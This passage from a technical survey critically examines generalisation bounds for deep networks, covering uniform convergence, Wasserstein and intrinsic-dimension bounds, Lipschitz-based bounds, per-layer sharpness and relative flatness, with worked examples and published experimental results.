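| Product of spectral norms | $n$ | grows 10 times |
| Norm-based bounds | at least $n^{0.68}$ | grow 4.8 times |

The bounds, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues, grew with more data even though the networks improved. By contrast, older bounds that count parameters shrink as $n$ grows, since the number of parameters stays fixed. The distance also grew with squared error, so its growth isn't peculiar to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards ever larger weights.

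A better reference point wouldn't have solved the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on independent samples, and the distance between the two networks in a pair also grew with $n$, so no single reference point can stay close to both.

They blame uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds, which limits the gap between training error and expected error for every model in a class at once. In their simplest example, each input consists of a signal that determines the label and a long vector of noise. Gradient descent on a linear classifier learns the signal but also adds the noise of each training example to the weights. This does almost no harm on new inputs, because their noise is nearly perpendicular to the training noise. But if the noise in every training example is reversed while the signal and label stay the same, the classifier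 gets all the altered examples wrong, even though its expected error is tiny.

The altered sample was just as likely to occur as the original. So for a typical sample, the class of classifiers that training can produce includes one that has an expected error of at most $\varepsilon$ but misclassifies every point in the sample. This is the classifier trained on the altered version of that sample. A bound on the difference between training error and expected error that holds for the whole class must therefore be at least $1-\varepsilon$. Restricting the class to classifiers that gradient descent finds doesn't help, because this classifier is one of them. PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in these examples.

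The result has limits, some of which Nagarajan and Kolter state. The norm-based bounds behaved better when training used larger batches. The proofs also leave open whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The result is consistent with classical theory. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence is necessary for a problem to be learnable under every distribution, but that this doesn't mean it can explain the success of one algorithm on one distribution.

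Another reply is to bound the error only of models that fit the sample perfectly, which excludes the mirror-image classifier because it gets every training example wrong. *On Uniform Convergence and Low Norm Interpolation Learning* (2022) examines this idea in a linear regression with "junk" features, which resemble the noise in the example above. There, a uniform bound over all small-norm predictors can't explain why the smallest-norm predictor that fits the data generalises, but a bound over only those that fit the data exactly can.

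Lei and Xie's bound for shallow networks is a case of uniform convergence. The online essay *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* therefore overstates Nagarajan and Kolter's result, at least for these networks, by treating it as the end of this line of research. But Lei and Xie's experiments varied the width of the network and not the number of examples, so they don't address the objection that such bounds grow with the number of examples.

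The objection that norms grow with the sample size $n$ is weaker when the extractor is frozen, because the extractor's norms were fixed before the new data arrived and don't depend on $n$. The head's norm can still grow with $n$, but it is no longer multiplied by the norms of several layers trained on the same data.

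## Bounds that pair the geometry of the features with the head's Lipschitz constant

Some bounds describe the extractor by how its features spread out, rather than by its weights as norm-based bounds do, because the head receives only the features. They describe the head by its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much it can amplify differences between features. If the features of training images and new images are distributed similarly, and the head's output changes slowly as the features change, then the losses on the two sets must be similar, regardless of the number of weights.

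### The distance between two sets of features

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into another by the cheapest plan. Suppose one set has features at 0 and 2 and the other at 1 and 3. Moving each point by 1 turns the first set into the second, and no plan is cheaper, so the distance is 1. For distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$,

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\inf\,\mathbb E\|z-z'\|=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(g)\le1}\big(\mathbb E_{z\sim\mu}\,g(z)-\mathbb E_{z'\sim\nu}\,g(z')\big),$$

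where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing points $z$ from $\mu$ with points $z'$ from $\nu$. The second equality, known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, brings in the head. If moving a feature vector by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$, then the average losses on the two sets differ by at most $L\,W_1$. This holds for every such head at once, however training found it.

The extractor that stores the training images and outputs ten zeros for any other image puts each class's training features at one point and the features of all new images at zero, a distance of 1 away. The inequality therefore allows for the network's failure. But finding this distance requires labelled new images, which could be used to measure the expected loss directly, so a useful theorem has to limit the distance without them.

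### Comparing one sample with another

Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, limit it by the typical distance between two independent samples. Their k-variance of a distribution $\mu$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_k(\mu)=\mathbb E\,W_1(S,S'),$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent samples of $k$ points each. If a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the k-variance is 0.5 for $k=1$ and about 0.056 for $k=100$.

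Fix an extractor and a margin threshold $\gamma$ in advance. Let $\mu_c$ be the distribution of the features of class $c$, $p_c$ the share of that class, and $n_c$ its number of training images. Let $L_c$ be a limit, for all heads under consideration, on how much the margin can change per unit of distance in feature space. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such head satisfies

$$P(\text{wrong class})\le\hat R_\gamma+\sum_c p_c\,\frac{L_c}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{Var}_{n_c}(\mu_c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

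The proof starts like that of a Rademacher bound, by considering how much a head's average loss can differ between two samples. It then replaces the class of heads with all functions that have the same Lipschitz constant, and duality turns the largest difference into a Wasserstein distance. Doubling the features and halving the head's weights doubles every k-variance and halves every $L_c$, so the bound does not change under this rescaling, although plain norms do.

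For the bound to be small, the features of each class must be close together and those of different classes must be far apart. Suppose every score has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and every image of two classes $y$ and $y'$ has a margin of at least $\gamma$. The difference between the two scores is then at least $\gamma$ on one class and at most $-\gamma$ on the other, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $2L$. By duality, the Wasserstein distance between the two classes' features is at least $\gamma/L$. The closer together the extractor places the classes, the larger the head's Lipschitz constant must therefore be to achieve the same margin. For example, if two classes are 0.5 apart, a margin of 2 requires a head with a Lipschitz constant of at least 4.

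The guarantee doesn't cover an extractor trained on the same images. Chuang and colleagues also prove a version that estimates the k-variance from data and adds a term for the estimation error, which they call the "generalization error" of the encoder. This term accounts only for random variation in the sample when the extractor is fixed. For the memorising extractor, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, the estimated k-variance is zero and all margins are 1. The formula would then give an upper bound on the error of about 0.2 at 95% confidence, although the true error is 0.9.

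### Ranking trained networks by k-variance

Chuang and colleagues nevertheless used the measure on networks whose extractors and heads had learned from the same images. They took eight collections of networks from a competition on predicting generalisation. The networks in each collection share a data set and general design but differ in settings such as depth and width. The score below measures how much information a normalised margin gives about the generalisation gap among networks with similar settings. A higher score is better, and 0 means the margin gives no information. The last four columns use margins divided by their gradient with respect to the features and then by either the ordinary variance of the features or their k-variance.

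| Networks | Spectral norms | Variance, first layer | Variance, deep layer | k-variance, first layer | k-variance, deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.3 | 19.2 | 38.2 | 18.0 | 40.9 |
| SVHN, network-in-network | 3.1 | 36.9 | 41.5 | 44.6 | 45.6 |
| CINIC-10, convolutional, batch norm | 0.2 | 31.7 | 6.6 | 30.6 | 6.5 |
| CINIC-10, convolutional | 2.9 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
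| Flowers, network-in-network | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Pets, network-in-network | 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 6.2 | 25.1 | 10.1 | 21.2 | 8.1 |

Measuring the features clearly works better than multiplying spectral norms, but the benefit of using the Wasserstein distance is much less clear. Chuang and colleagues report that k-variance does best on six of the eight tasks, but that count includes a second version of their measure, which uses an estimated Lipschitz constant in place of the gradient. In a like-for-like comparison, with each measure taken at its better layer, k-variance does better on three tasks and ordinary variance on five. The best layer also changes from task to task, so someone with a new network would not know in advance where to split it into feature extractor and head.

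A separate test compared two wide residual networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly. One was trained on true labels and had a generalisation gap of 12.9%, while the other was trained on random labels and had a gap of 89.7%. Their raw margins were hard to tell apart, but their margins divided by k-variance clearly differed. The features of the network trained on random labels were less tightly clustered.

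None of these scores is a guarantee, partly because of the Lipschitz constant. For the second version, Chuang and colleagues use the steepest gradient found at any training image, which can underestimate the true constant but not overestimate it. Replacing it with the product of spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the constant, cut the score on the first task from 30.4 to 1.1. For the gradient-normalised version, they set the constant to 1, which is correct wherever the margin is linear. But the gradient can jump where a ReLU switches on or off, and the normalised margin then jumps too. A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so their theorem gives no finite bound for such heads.

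### Intrinsic dimension and the theorem of Yu and colleagues

The k-variance shrinks with more data at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension of the features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they can vary around a typical point. Features that lie on a curve have dimension 1, even if each is a list of 512 numbers. A set has dimension $d$ if covering it takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ balls of diameter $\varepsilon$. Covering it with $n$ balls therefore requires a diameter of at least about $n^{-1/d}$, and $n$ sample points can't represent the set in finer detail than that.

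| Dimension $d$ | $n^{-1/d}$ for $n=10{,}000$ | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.16 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 0.63 | about a million times |

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, use this rate to build a bound. They split a $J$-layer network $f$ after layer $k$ into $\varphi_k$, the part up to the cut, and $h_k$, the rest. Let $d_k$ be the dimension of the features $\varphi_k(x)$. Their definition of this dimension ignores a vanishing fraction of unusual points and is always at least 2, so the rate is never better than $n^{-1/2}$.

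The labels complicate the argument. Two images can have almost the same features and different labels, in which case the loss jumps between them. The proof therefore replaces each label $Y$, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, with $h_k^*(\varphi_k(x))$, the best possible prediction from the features. The assumptions are as follows:

- The network $f$ is fixed before the sample arrives.
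- No two feature vectors at layer $k$ are further apart than $D_k$, measured by the sum of absolute differences.
- Both $h_k$ and $h_k^*$ are Lipschitz.
- The loss changes by at most $M$ per unit change in the prediction and at most $M^*$ per unit change in the label, coordinate by coordinate.
- The loss of the best possible predictor is bounded.

For any $\epsilon>0$ and large enough $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap $L(f)-\hat L(f)$ is then at most the minimum over $k=0,\dots,J$ of

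$$\begin{aligned}&\Lambda_k\left(C_k\,n^{-1/(d_k+\epsilon)}+D_k\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2(J+1)/\delta)}{2n}}\right)\\&\qquad+M^*\left(2\,\mathbb E\|Y-h_k^*(\varphi_k(x))\|_1+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2(J+1)/\delta)}{n}}\right),\end{aligned}$$

$$\Lambda_k=M\,\mathrm{Lip}(h_k)+M^*\,\mathrm{Lip}(h_k^*).$$

The constant $C_k$ depends on the features and has no stated value. The published proof also mixes two norms, which loses a factor of up to the square root of the number of classes (about 3.2 for CIFAR-10), but this doesn't affect the rate.

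The extractor enters the bound through $d_k$, $C_k$ and $D_k$, and the head through its Lipschitz constant. The remaining quantities depend on how well the features determine the label. In a two-class problem where the less likely label occurs 10% of the time at every point, $\mathbb E\|Y-h_k^*\|_1=0.36$, and the bound stays above $0.72\,M^*$ however large the sample. If the features determine the label exactly, this expectation is zero, but $h_k^*$ must then change from one label to the other between the features of the two classes. If the nearest features of the two classes are 0.1 apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 14.

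Yu and colleagues expect early layers to have high dimension and low sensitivity, and late layers the reverse, so that the minimum falls at the best compromise. At the last layer the features are the scores themselves, and no later layers amplify them. They think this leaves dimension as the main influence and explains why it predicts generalisation so well there. But doubling the head's weights doubles all the scores, $C_J$ and $D_J$. These constants now include the head's sensitivity, so comparing two networks by dimension alone is fair only if their scores have similar scales.

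### What the theorem adds for a fixed predictor

The theorem is unnecessary for a network fixed before the sample is drawn, because Hoeffding's inequality already bounds the gap. For 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, that bound is 0.012 with 95% confidence. With ten-dimensional features, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.40 before any constants, and reducing it to 0.012 would take about $10^{19}$ examples. Even a very low dimension would not make the theorem's guarantee tighter than Hoeffding's, because the theorem also contains a term of the same form as Hoeffding's, multiplied by $\Lambda_kD_k$.

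Hoeffding's inequality fails on the data that trained the network, and Yu and colleagues say their bound does not apply there. They compute dimensions and distances from held-out images because the dependence of training features on the learned weights "would violate the i.i.d. assumption". But they also say that their experiments take the empirical loss from the training set, while their appendix describes a gap between validation and test losses. In the abstract of the conference version of *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, they call the bound "post-hoc" and limit it to the gap between expected loss and "held-out empirical risk". That gap is sampling error, which averages to zero, and is different from the gap that arises because a network has fitted its training data.

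The proof establishes more than the theorem states. For a given cut, the random quantities depend on the extractor and the sample, and the head enters only through its Lipschitz constant. If the extractor is frozen, the bound therefore holds simultaneously for all heads with a given constant, including one trained on the same sample. Hoeffding's inequality does not give such a uniform bound. The rate is slow because the bound covers every Lipschitz head, even a deep one. It is needlessly slow for a linear head, for which the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the dimension of the features.

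### Evidence that dimension matters

Yu and colleagues first checked the $n^{-1/d}$ rate on the features of small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. With the dimension fixed, the Wasserstein distance between samples of MNIST features fell roughly as a power of the sample size, as the theory requires. With the sample size fixed, the distance grew roughly exponentially with the dimension, which they also count as agreement with the theory. However, $n^{-1/d}$ grows ever more slowly with $d$ and never exceeds 1, so exponential growth must come from the unspecified constant.

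They then fine-tuned five ResNets of 18 to 152 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and treated each class in each network as one data point, which gave 50 points for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Classes whose last-layer features had a higher dimension also had larger gaps and larger Wasserstein distances. The points are not independent, because a class that is hard for one ResNet is usually hard for the others. A class of varied images could also have both a high dimension and a large gap without one causing the other. Across 13 layers of the 152-layer ResNet, the correlation with the gap was weak in the early layers and rose sharply after layer 140.

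Yu and colleagues didn't have training losses for the larger models, so they used test accuracy instead of the generalisation gap. They compared ten ConvNeXt image models (82.9% to 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet) and twelve language models (60.0% to 91.5% accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another). More accurate models had lower-dimensional features in both groups. This pattern is useful, but a theorem about the gap doesn't predict it, because a model can have low accuracy and no gap.

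The dimension estimator, which uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours, raises another doubt. With 500 points per class on CIFAR-10, the correlation with the gap improved as the number of neighbours rose from 100 to 500, and Yu and colleagues conclude that global dimension predicts generalisation better than local dimension. But the dimension in the theorem is local, defined in the limit of ever smaller balls. The quantity that predicts the gap may therefore be closer to the overall spread of a class, which would fit the good results of ordinary variance in the competition.

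The only experiment that deliberately changed the features supports pairing their geometry with the head's Lipschitz constant. Yu and colleagues narrowed the third layer of a six-layer dense network from 100 units to 10. The dimension of the features fell, but the product of spectral norms rose, and the generalisation gap did not steadily shrink. A low dimension alone evidently isn't enough to reduce the gap, although one small network can't show how the two quantities trade off in general. The paper names the dataset as CIFAR-10 in the main text and MNIST in the appendix; the network's 784 inputs match MNIST.

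### When the extractor has learned from the sample

In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024) prove a Wasserstein bound that holds for weights trained on the same sample. It bounds the generalisation gap averaged over training sets. For given trained weights, they compare the distribution of a training example's features and label with that of a new example, and overfitting appears as a distance between the two distributions.

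Their main example has two classes of Gaussian data centred at $\pm\mu_0$, and a linear network whose combined weights equal the average of the training examples after flipping the sign of those in the negative class. Given these weights, the distribution of a positive training example is centred on the weights, while that of a new positive example is centred on $\mu_0$. With 100 examples in two dimensions, $\mu_0=(0.5,0)$ and unit noise, their formula bounds the expected generalisation gap by about 0.43, for a loss between 0 and 4. This calculation requires the true distribution, and for a real network nobody knows how the training examples are distributed given the weights.

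He and colleagues also take a minimum over layers, multiplying the distance at each layer by the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify it, or by 1 if that factor is below 1. They call the layer with the smallest product the generalisation funnel and report that it can be layer 3, 5 or 7 of a ten-layer network. But later layers can't increase the distance by more than this factor, so the distance at the output is never larger than the product at any earlier layer. The last layer therefore always attains the minimum. The reported funnels arise because the calculation drops the amplification factor. Yu and colleagues' minimum isn't trivial in this way, since the best possible predictor also changes from layer to layer.

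### Lipschitz constants measured on the training data

All these bounds are weaker when the head is deep and its Lipschitz constant can only be bounded by a product of spectral norms. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka explain in *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) that a ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of input space. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope in any region, including regions without data, so the slopes at the training images may be far smaller. Chuang and colleagues simply inserted those slopes into their formula. Wei and Ma prove in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019) what has to be added to make such a step valid.

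For each layer $j$ of a network with smooth activations in place of ReLUs, they record three quantities:

- $t_{j-1}$, the length of the longest input that the layer receives from any training image,
- $\sigma_j$, the largest spectral norm, over the training images, of the Jacobian from the layer's output to the network's output (the matrix of derivatives, which gives the local amplification), and
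- $a_j$, the distance of the layer's weights from a reference in the (2,1) norm.

If every training image has a margin of at least $\gamma>0$, the leading part of the bound is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac1{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_j(\sigma_j\,a_j\,t_{j-1})^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

This bound has the same form as the one by Bartlett and colleagues, but it replaces products of spectral norms with measured lengths and slopes, and none of its terms can be larger than the corresponding term in theirs. As in the composition rule, the head's term includes the length of the features, and the extractor's term for each layer includes the amplification by the layers after it.

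A bound requires a class of networks fixed before the data arrive, but the class of networks with small slopes on the sample depends on that sample. Wei and Ma therefore change the loss instead of restricting the class. Their new loss rises smoothly to 1 wherever a slope or length exceeds a set limit. It is never below the original loss, and the two are equal on the training data as long as the limits hold there, so a bound for the new loss also bounds the original. The new loss must also have a modest Lipschitz constant. Limiting the Jacobians between every pair of layers achieves this, but limiting only the slopes to the output does not, because each such slope depends on all the layers in between.

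This adds to the bound terms that involve ratios of those Jacobians and a second norm of the weights. The resulting bound grows polynomially with depth, whereas a product of norms can grow exponentially, but the polynomial is steep. In a simplified version, the number of layers is cubed. With 18 layers and 50,000 examples, depth and sample size alone contribute a factor of 26, even if all slopes and lengths equal 1, before the weight norms and logarithms are included. Wei and Ma say that the full theorem is considerably better than this simplification, but they don't report a value below 1. They only sketch a version for ReLU networks, and it also requires the ReLU inputs to stay away from zero.

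This theorem holds for all networks at once, so unlike the theorems of Chuang and Yu and their colleagues, it covers a network whose extractor and head were trained on the same sample. But the bound again depends on the extractor's weights, through $a_j$, and the only geometric property of the features it includes is their length.

Training choices that help in practice also affect the measured quantities. In a 16-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the largest products of feature length and slope, divided by the margin, were far smaller with batch normalisation than without it. Wei and Ma then penalised the slopes of the margin directly. This reduced test error from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate, from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation, and from 6.20% to 5.57% with layer normalisation in place of batch normalisation. All three setups were weaker versions of the standard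 recipe, and even with the penalty none matched the 4.43% that the standard recipe reached without it.

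## Sharpness measured part by part

The slopes in Wei and Ma's theorem describe how the output responds to a change in the features. Sharpness concerns changes in the weights, but it is related to these slopes because a small change in a layer's weights can have the same effect as a small change in its input. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on sharpness and can use a separate measurement of it for each part of the network.

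### A noise level for each part

The Gaussian distributions $P$ and $Q$ in the PAC-Bayes bound can have a different standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in each layer $j$. Let $d_j$ be the distance between the layer's trained and reference weights. If the noise is independent from layer to layer, the divergence is a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_j\frac{d_j^2}{2\sigma_j^2}.$$

Noise also raises the training loss. Let $T_j$ be the trace of layer $j$'s block of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss), that is, the sum of the curvatures in that layer's individual weights. For small noise around a minimum,

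$$\mathbb E\,\hat L(w+u)-\hat L(w)\approx\frac12\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,T_j.$$

The first-order terms vanish because the gradient is zero at a minimum, and the terms that mix two layers vanish because the noise is independent across layers. The right-hand side is the average form of sharpness, split by layer.

If we allow a total rise of $r$ in the loss, the noise levels that minimise the divergence satisfy $\sigma_j^2\propto d_j/\sqrt{T_j}$, and the divergence becomes

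$$\frac{1}{4r}\Big(\sum_j d_j\sqrt{T_j}\Big)^2,\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac1{4r}\Big(\sum_jd_j^2\Big)\Big(\sum_jT_j\Big)$$

with one noise level for all layers. Consider an invented network in which the extractor has moved further but the loss is more sensitive to the head, and allow a rise of 0.05:

| Part | Distance $d$ | Trace $T$ | Charge $d\sqrt T$ | Best noise | Common noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
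| Extractor | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.077 |
| Head | 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.042 | 0.077 |

Separate noise levels reduce the divergence from 8,585 to 980. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the noisy network's generalisation gap falls from 0.29 to 0.10. Choosing the levels after training adds only $\ln10{,}000\approx9.2$ to the divergence, by a union bound over 100 levels for each part.

Rescaling the layers also leaves the term $d_j\sqrt{T_j}$ unchanged if the reference is zero, because $d_j$ grows by the same factor by which $\sqrt{T_j}$ shrinks. If the reference is a random starting point, the term stays unchanged only if the reference is rescaled too.

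The second-order approximation can hide a large error. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, write the rise in loss exactly, as the curvature term plus a remainder that accounts for how curvature changes within the range of the noise. One function they consider is a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings. Their bound for it becomes non-vacuous at 8,192 examples if they estimate the remainder numerically. With a proven limit on the remainder, the bound needs about two billion examples, although only about a million such strings exist.

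Their bound also assumes that the trained transformer's norm and sharpness are no greater than those of a transformer whose weights they set by hand. In their experiments, both were lower in trained networks by a factor of roughly 100. Lintilhac and Shaikh use a single noise level and suggest that separate levels could tighten the remainder.

### Perturbed weights as perturbed features

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, measure the sharpness of a single layer and relate it to the features that the layer receives. They write the network as $f(x)=g(w\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ produces $m$ features, $w$ is the weight matrix of the first layer after the cut, and $g$ is everything that follows. For any $m\times m$ matrix $A$,

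$$g\big(w(\varphi(x)+A\varphi(x))\big)=g\big((w+wA)\varphi(x)\big).$$

Changing the features by $A\varphi(x)$ therefore has the same effect as changing the weights by $wA$, so we can perturb the weights to find out how the head would respond to features slightly different from those of the training images.

New images have such features, if all goes well. To make this precise, surround the features of each training image with a small cloud of random displacements $\xi_i$, and let $y(z)$ be the correct label for features $z$. Define

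$$\tilde L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{\xi_i}\,\ell\big(g(w(\varphi(x_i)+\xi_i)),\,y(\varphi(x_i)+\xi_i)\big),$$

the average loss over the clouds. Then

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)=\underbrace{L(f)-\tilde L}_{\text{representativeness}}+\underbrace{\tilde L-\hat L(f)}_{\text{feature robustness}}.$$

The first difference is small if the clouds together resemble the features of new images. The second is small if the loss hardly changes within each cloud. The split is an identity that holds for clouds of any shape, so it is informative only when the clouds are well chosen. If they shrink to points, for example, feature robustness is zero and representativeness equals the whole gap.

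The extractor that memorises its training images shows why both terms matter. Its head may be perfectly robust around the training features, but the extractor maps every new image to zero, far from any cloud of training features. It also violates the theory's assumption that the features determine the label, because it gives new images of all ten classes the same features.

### The definition of relative flatness

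Let $w_s$ be the $s$-th row of $w$, and let $H_{s,s'}$ be the block of the Hessian that contains the second derivatives with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. Relative flatness is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Despite the name, a small value means a flat minimum. Petzka and colleagues prove that at a local minimum, for random features changes of relative size at most $\delta$ whose directions are uniformly distributed, the average loss rises by at most

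$$\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\,\kappa$$

plus terms of order $\delta^3$. For a linear model with squared loss, $\kappa$ is a constant times the squared length of the weights, the penalty used in ridge regression.

We can check this on the two-weight network with $\varphi(x)=\max(0,ux)$ and $h(z)=vz$. With $u=2$ and $v=3$, the curvature for the head's weight is 4, so $\kappa=3^2\times4=36$. A 10% change in the feature should therefore raise the loss by $0.01\times36/2=0.18$. Direct calculation gives the same increase, since the output moves from 6 to 6.6 and $0.6^2/2=0.18$. After the rescaling by 100, $\kappa=0.03^2\times40{,}000$ is still 36, because scaling a layer up multiplies the inner products by the square of the factor and divides the curvatures by the same amount.

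The extractor's weight has curvature 9, so its relative flatness is $2^2\times9=36$ as well. By this measure, the two parts are equally sharp.

Rescaling individual features by different factors can still change $\kappa$ at the layer that receives them. Petzka and colleagues prevent this by first standardising each feature using its variance on the sample.

The link between $\kappa$ and feature robustness also requires the correct label to stay constant within each cloud. Perturbing the weights shows how the loss changes while the labels stay fixed. If a small step in feature space turns a truck into a car, a head whose output stays constant is robust but wrong. The condition is plausible for object classification but much less so for regression, where the target usually varies with the input.

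Petzka and colleagues tested it on artificial data with two clusters per class, drawing 100 training sets of 500 points for each distance between clusters. The correlation between $\kappa$ and the gap grew with the distance and disappeared when the clusters were so close together that labels were no longer locally constant.

### The resulting bound

To limit representativeness without knowing the distribution, Petzka and colleagues use density estimation, which reconstructs a distribution from the points drawn from it. If the features have a smooth density and nearly constant labels around the training points, then with probability at least $1-\delta'$ the gap is at most about

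$$n^{-2/(4+m)}\left(\frac{\kappa}{2m}+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt{\delta'}}\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the distribution of the features and the largest possible loss. The head enters through $\kappa$ and the extractor through $m$, $C_1$ and $C_2$.

This guarantee is very weak. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18 and 50,000 images, the factor in front is 0.96, and halving it would take $2^{258}$ times as much data. Like the theorems of Chuang and Yu and their colleagues, the bound also doesn't cover an extractor trained on the same images. The bound is for the worst case over all smooth densities, and Petzka and colleagues expect real features to be far easier. On artificial data, an estimate of representativeness plus the flatness term came close to the true gap, but they note that such an estimate is no longer a bound. The evidence for $\kappa$ as a measure of generalisation is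 therefore mainly experimental.

### Tests on trained classifiers

Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until the training loss fell below 0.1. They varied the starting weights, optimiser, learning rate and batch size (64 to 1,024) to obtain 110 minima. Relative flatness of the last layer correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than the trace of the Hessian, the norm of the weights, a PAC-Bayes flatness measure and the Fisher–Rao norm. When they rescaled layers by random factors between 5 and 25, the correlations for the trace, the weight norm and the PAC-Bayes measure dropped substantially. Like relative flatness, the Fisher–Rao norm is unchanged by rescaling, but it had the weakest correlation in the original comparison, so invariance alone evidently doesn't make a measure informative.

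Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, compute the curvature of a linear head exactly instead of estimating it. For cross-entropy loss and a single image with predicted probabilities $p_s$, the trace of each block is $p_s(1-p_s)\|\varphi(x)\|^2$ if $s=s'$ and $-p_sp_{s'}\|\varphi(x)\|^2$ otherwise. Inserting this into the definition gives

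$$\kappa=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\varphi(x_i)\|^2\sum_s p_s(x_i)\,\|w_s-\bar w(x_i)\|^2,\qquad \bar w(x)=\sum_sp_s(x)\,w_s.$$

So $\kappa$ is large when the feature vectors have large norms, the rows of the head's weight matrix differ and the predictions are uncertain. As the network becomes certain of one class, the inner sum goes to zero.

This creates a problem that invariance under rescaling doesn't solve. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's logit on a training image is 2 higher than the other. Multiplying every number in the head by 5 changes no predictions, so the error rate stays the same, but $\kappa$ falls by a factor of about 93. On a new image where the wrong class's logit was 2 higher, the cross-entropy loss rises from 2.1 to 10. The minimum looks much flatter, but the gap between training and test loss may well have grown. In terms of the split, feature robustness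 has improved and representativeness has become worse.

Taleghani and colleagues then trained 84 networks on CIFAR-10, all starting from a pretrained ResNet-18. Their measure had a correlation of 0.58 with the gap and a rank correlation of 0.76. The two correlations were 0.49 and 0.44 for DenseNet-121, but only 0.08 and 0.12 for VGG-16. They describe the correlation as consistently positive, but for VGG-16 the measure explains less than 1% of the variation in the gap. Their formula also leaves out the products of different rows, so adding the same vector to every row changes the measure but not the predictions. The full expression above doesn't have this defect.

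A comparison of training data gives a less favourable picture. Taleghani and colleagues trained 20 networks with each of four kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images to add variety:

| Augmentation | Gap | Average $\kappa$ | Rank correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| Crops and flips | 0.179 | 4.3 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 0.178 | 4.7 | 0.70 |
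| Mixup | 0.194 | 5.0 | 0.73 |

Within each group, flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps. But the networks trained without augmentation were the flattest of the four groups and had the largest gap, so using $\kappa$ to choose between the four methods would have picked the one that generalised worst. A likely reason is that augmentation leaves the network less certain of its predictions. Mixup, for instance, trains on blends of two images with blended labels.

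### Neural collapse and delayed generalisation

The features also change late in training, in a pattern called neural collapse. The features of each class shrink towards their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and each row of the head lines up with the average of its class. Collapse and flatness both often accompany good generalisation. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, try to separate the two.

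The first experiment used grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later. A two-layer transformer learned addition modulo a prime number from half of all possible sums. The features began to cluster while the network was still memorising, but $\kappa$ stayed high until generalisation began, then fell sharply. Flatness was therefore a better indicator than clustering of when generalisation began, although this doesn't show that flatness caused it.

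Next they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra term that penalised clustering. The features did not collapse, while accuracy and $\kappa$ stayed about the same as in ordinary training. This is good evidence that collapse isn't necessary, at least for a network with 78% accuracy. With data augmentation, which raised accuracy to 94%, the same penalty no longer prevented clustering, so the experiment doesn't show whether collapse is necessary in stronger networks.

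For the opposite test, Han and colleagues rewarded large values of $\kappa$. To keep training stable, they fixed the length of the features at 1 and capped the Frobenius norm of the head at $b$. They measured flatness by a simpler upper bound on $\kappa$, $\|w\|_F^2\,\|\varphi(x)\|^2\,(1-\sum_sp_s^2)$. With $K$ classes, this bound can't exceed $b^2(1-1/K)$, which gives the last column of the table. SST-5 is a dataset of sentences labelled with five grades of sentiment.

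| Network and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, rewarded for sharpness | Measured value | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% | above 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% | above 600 | 720 |

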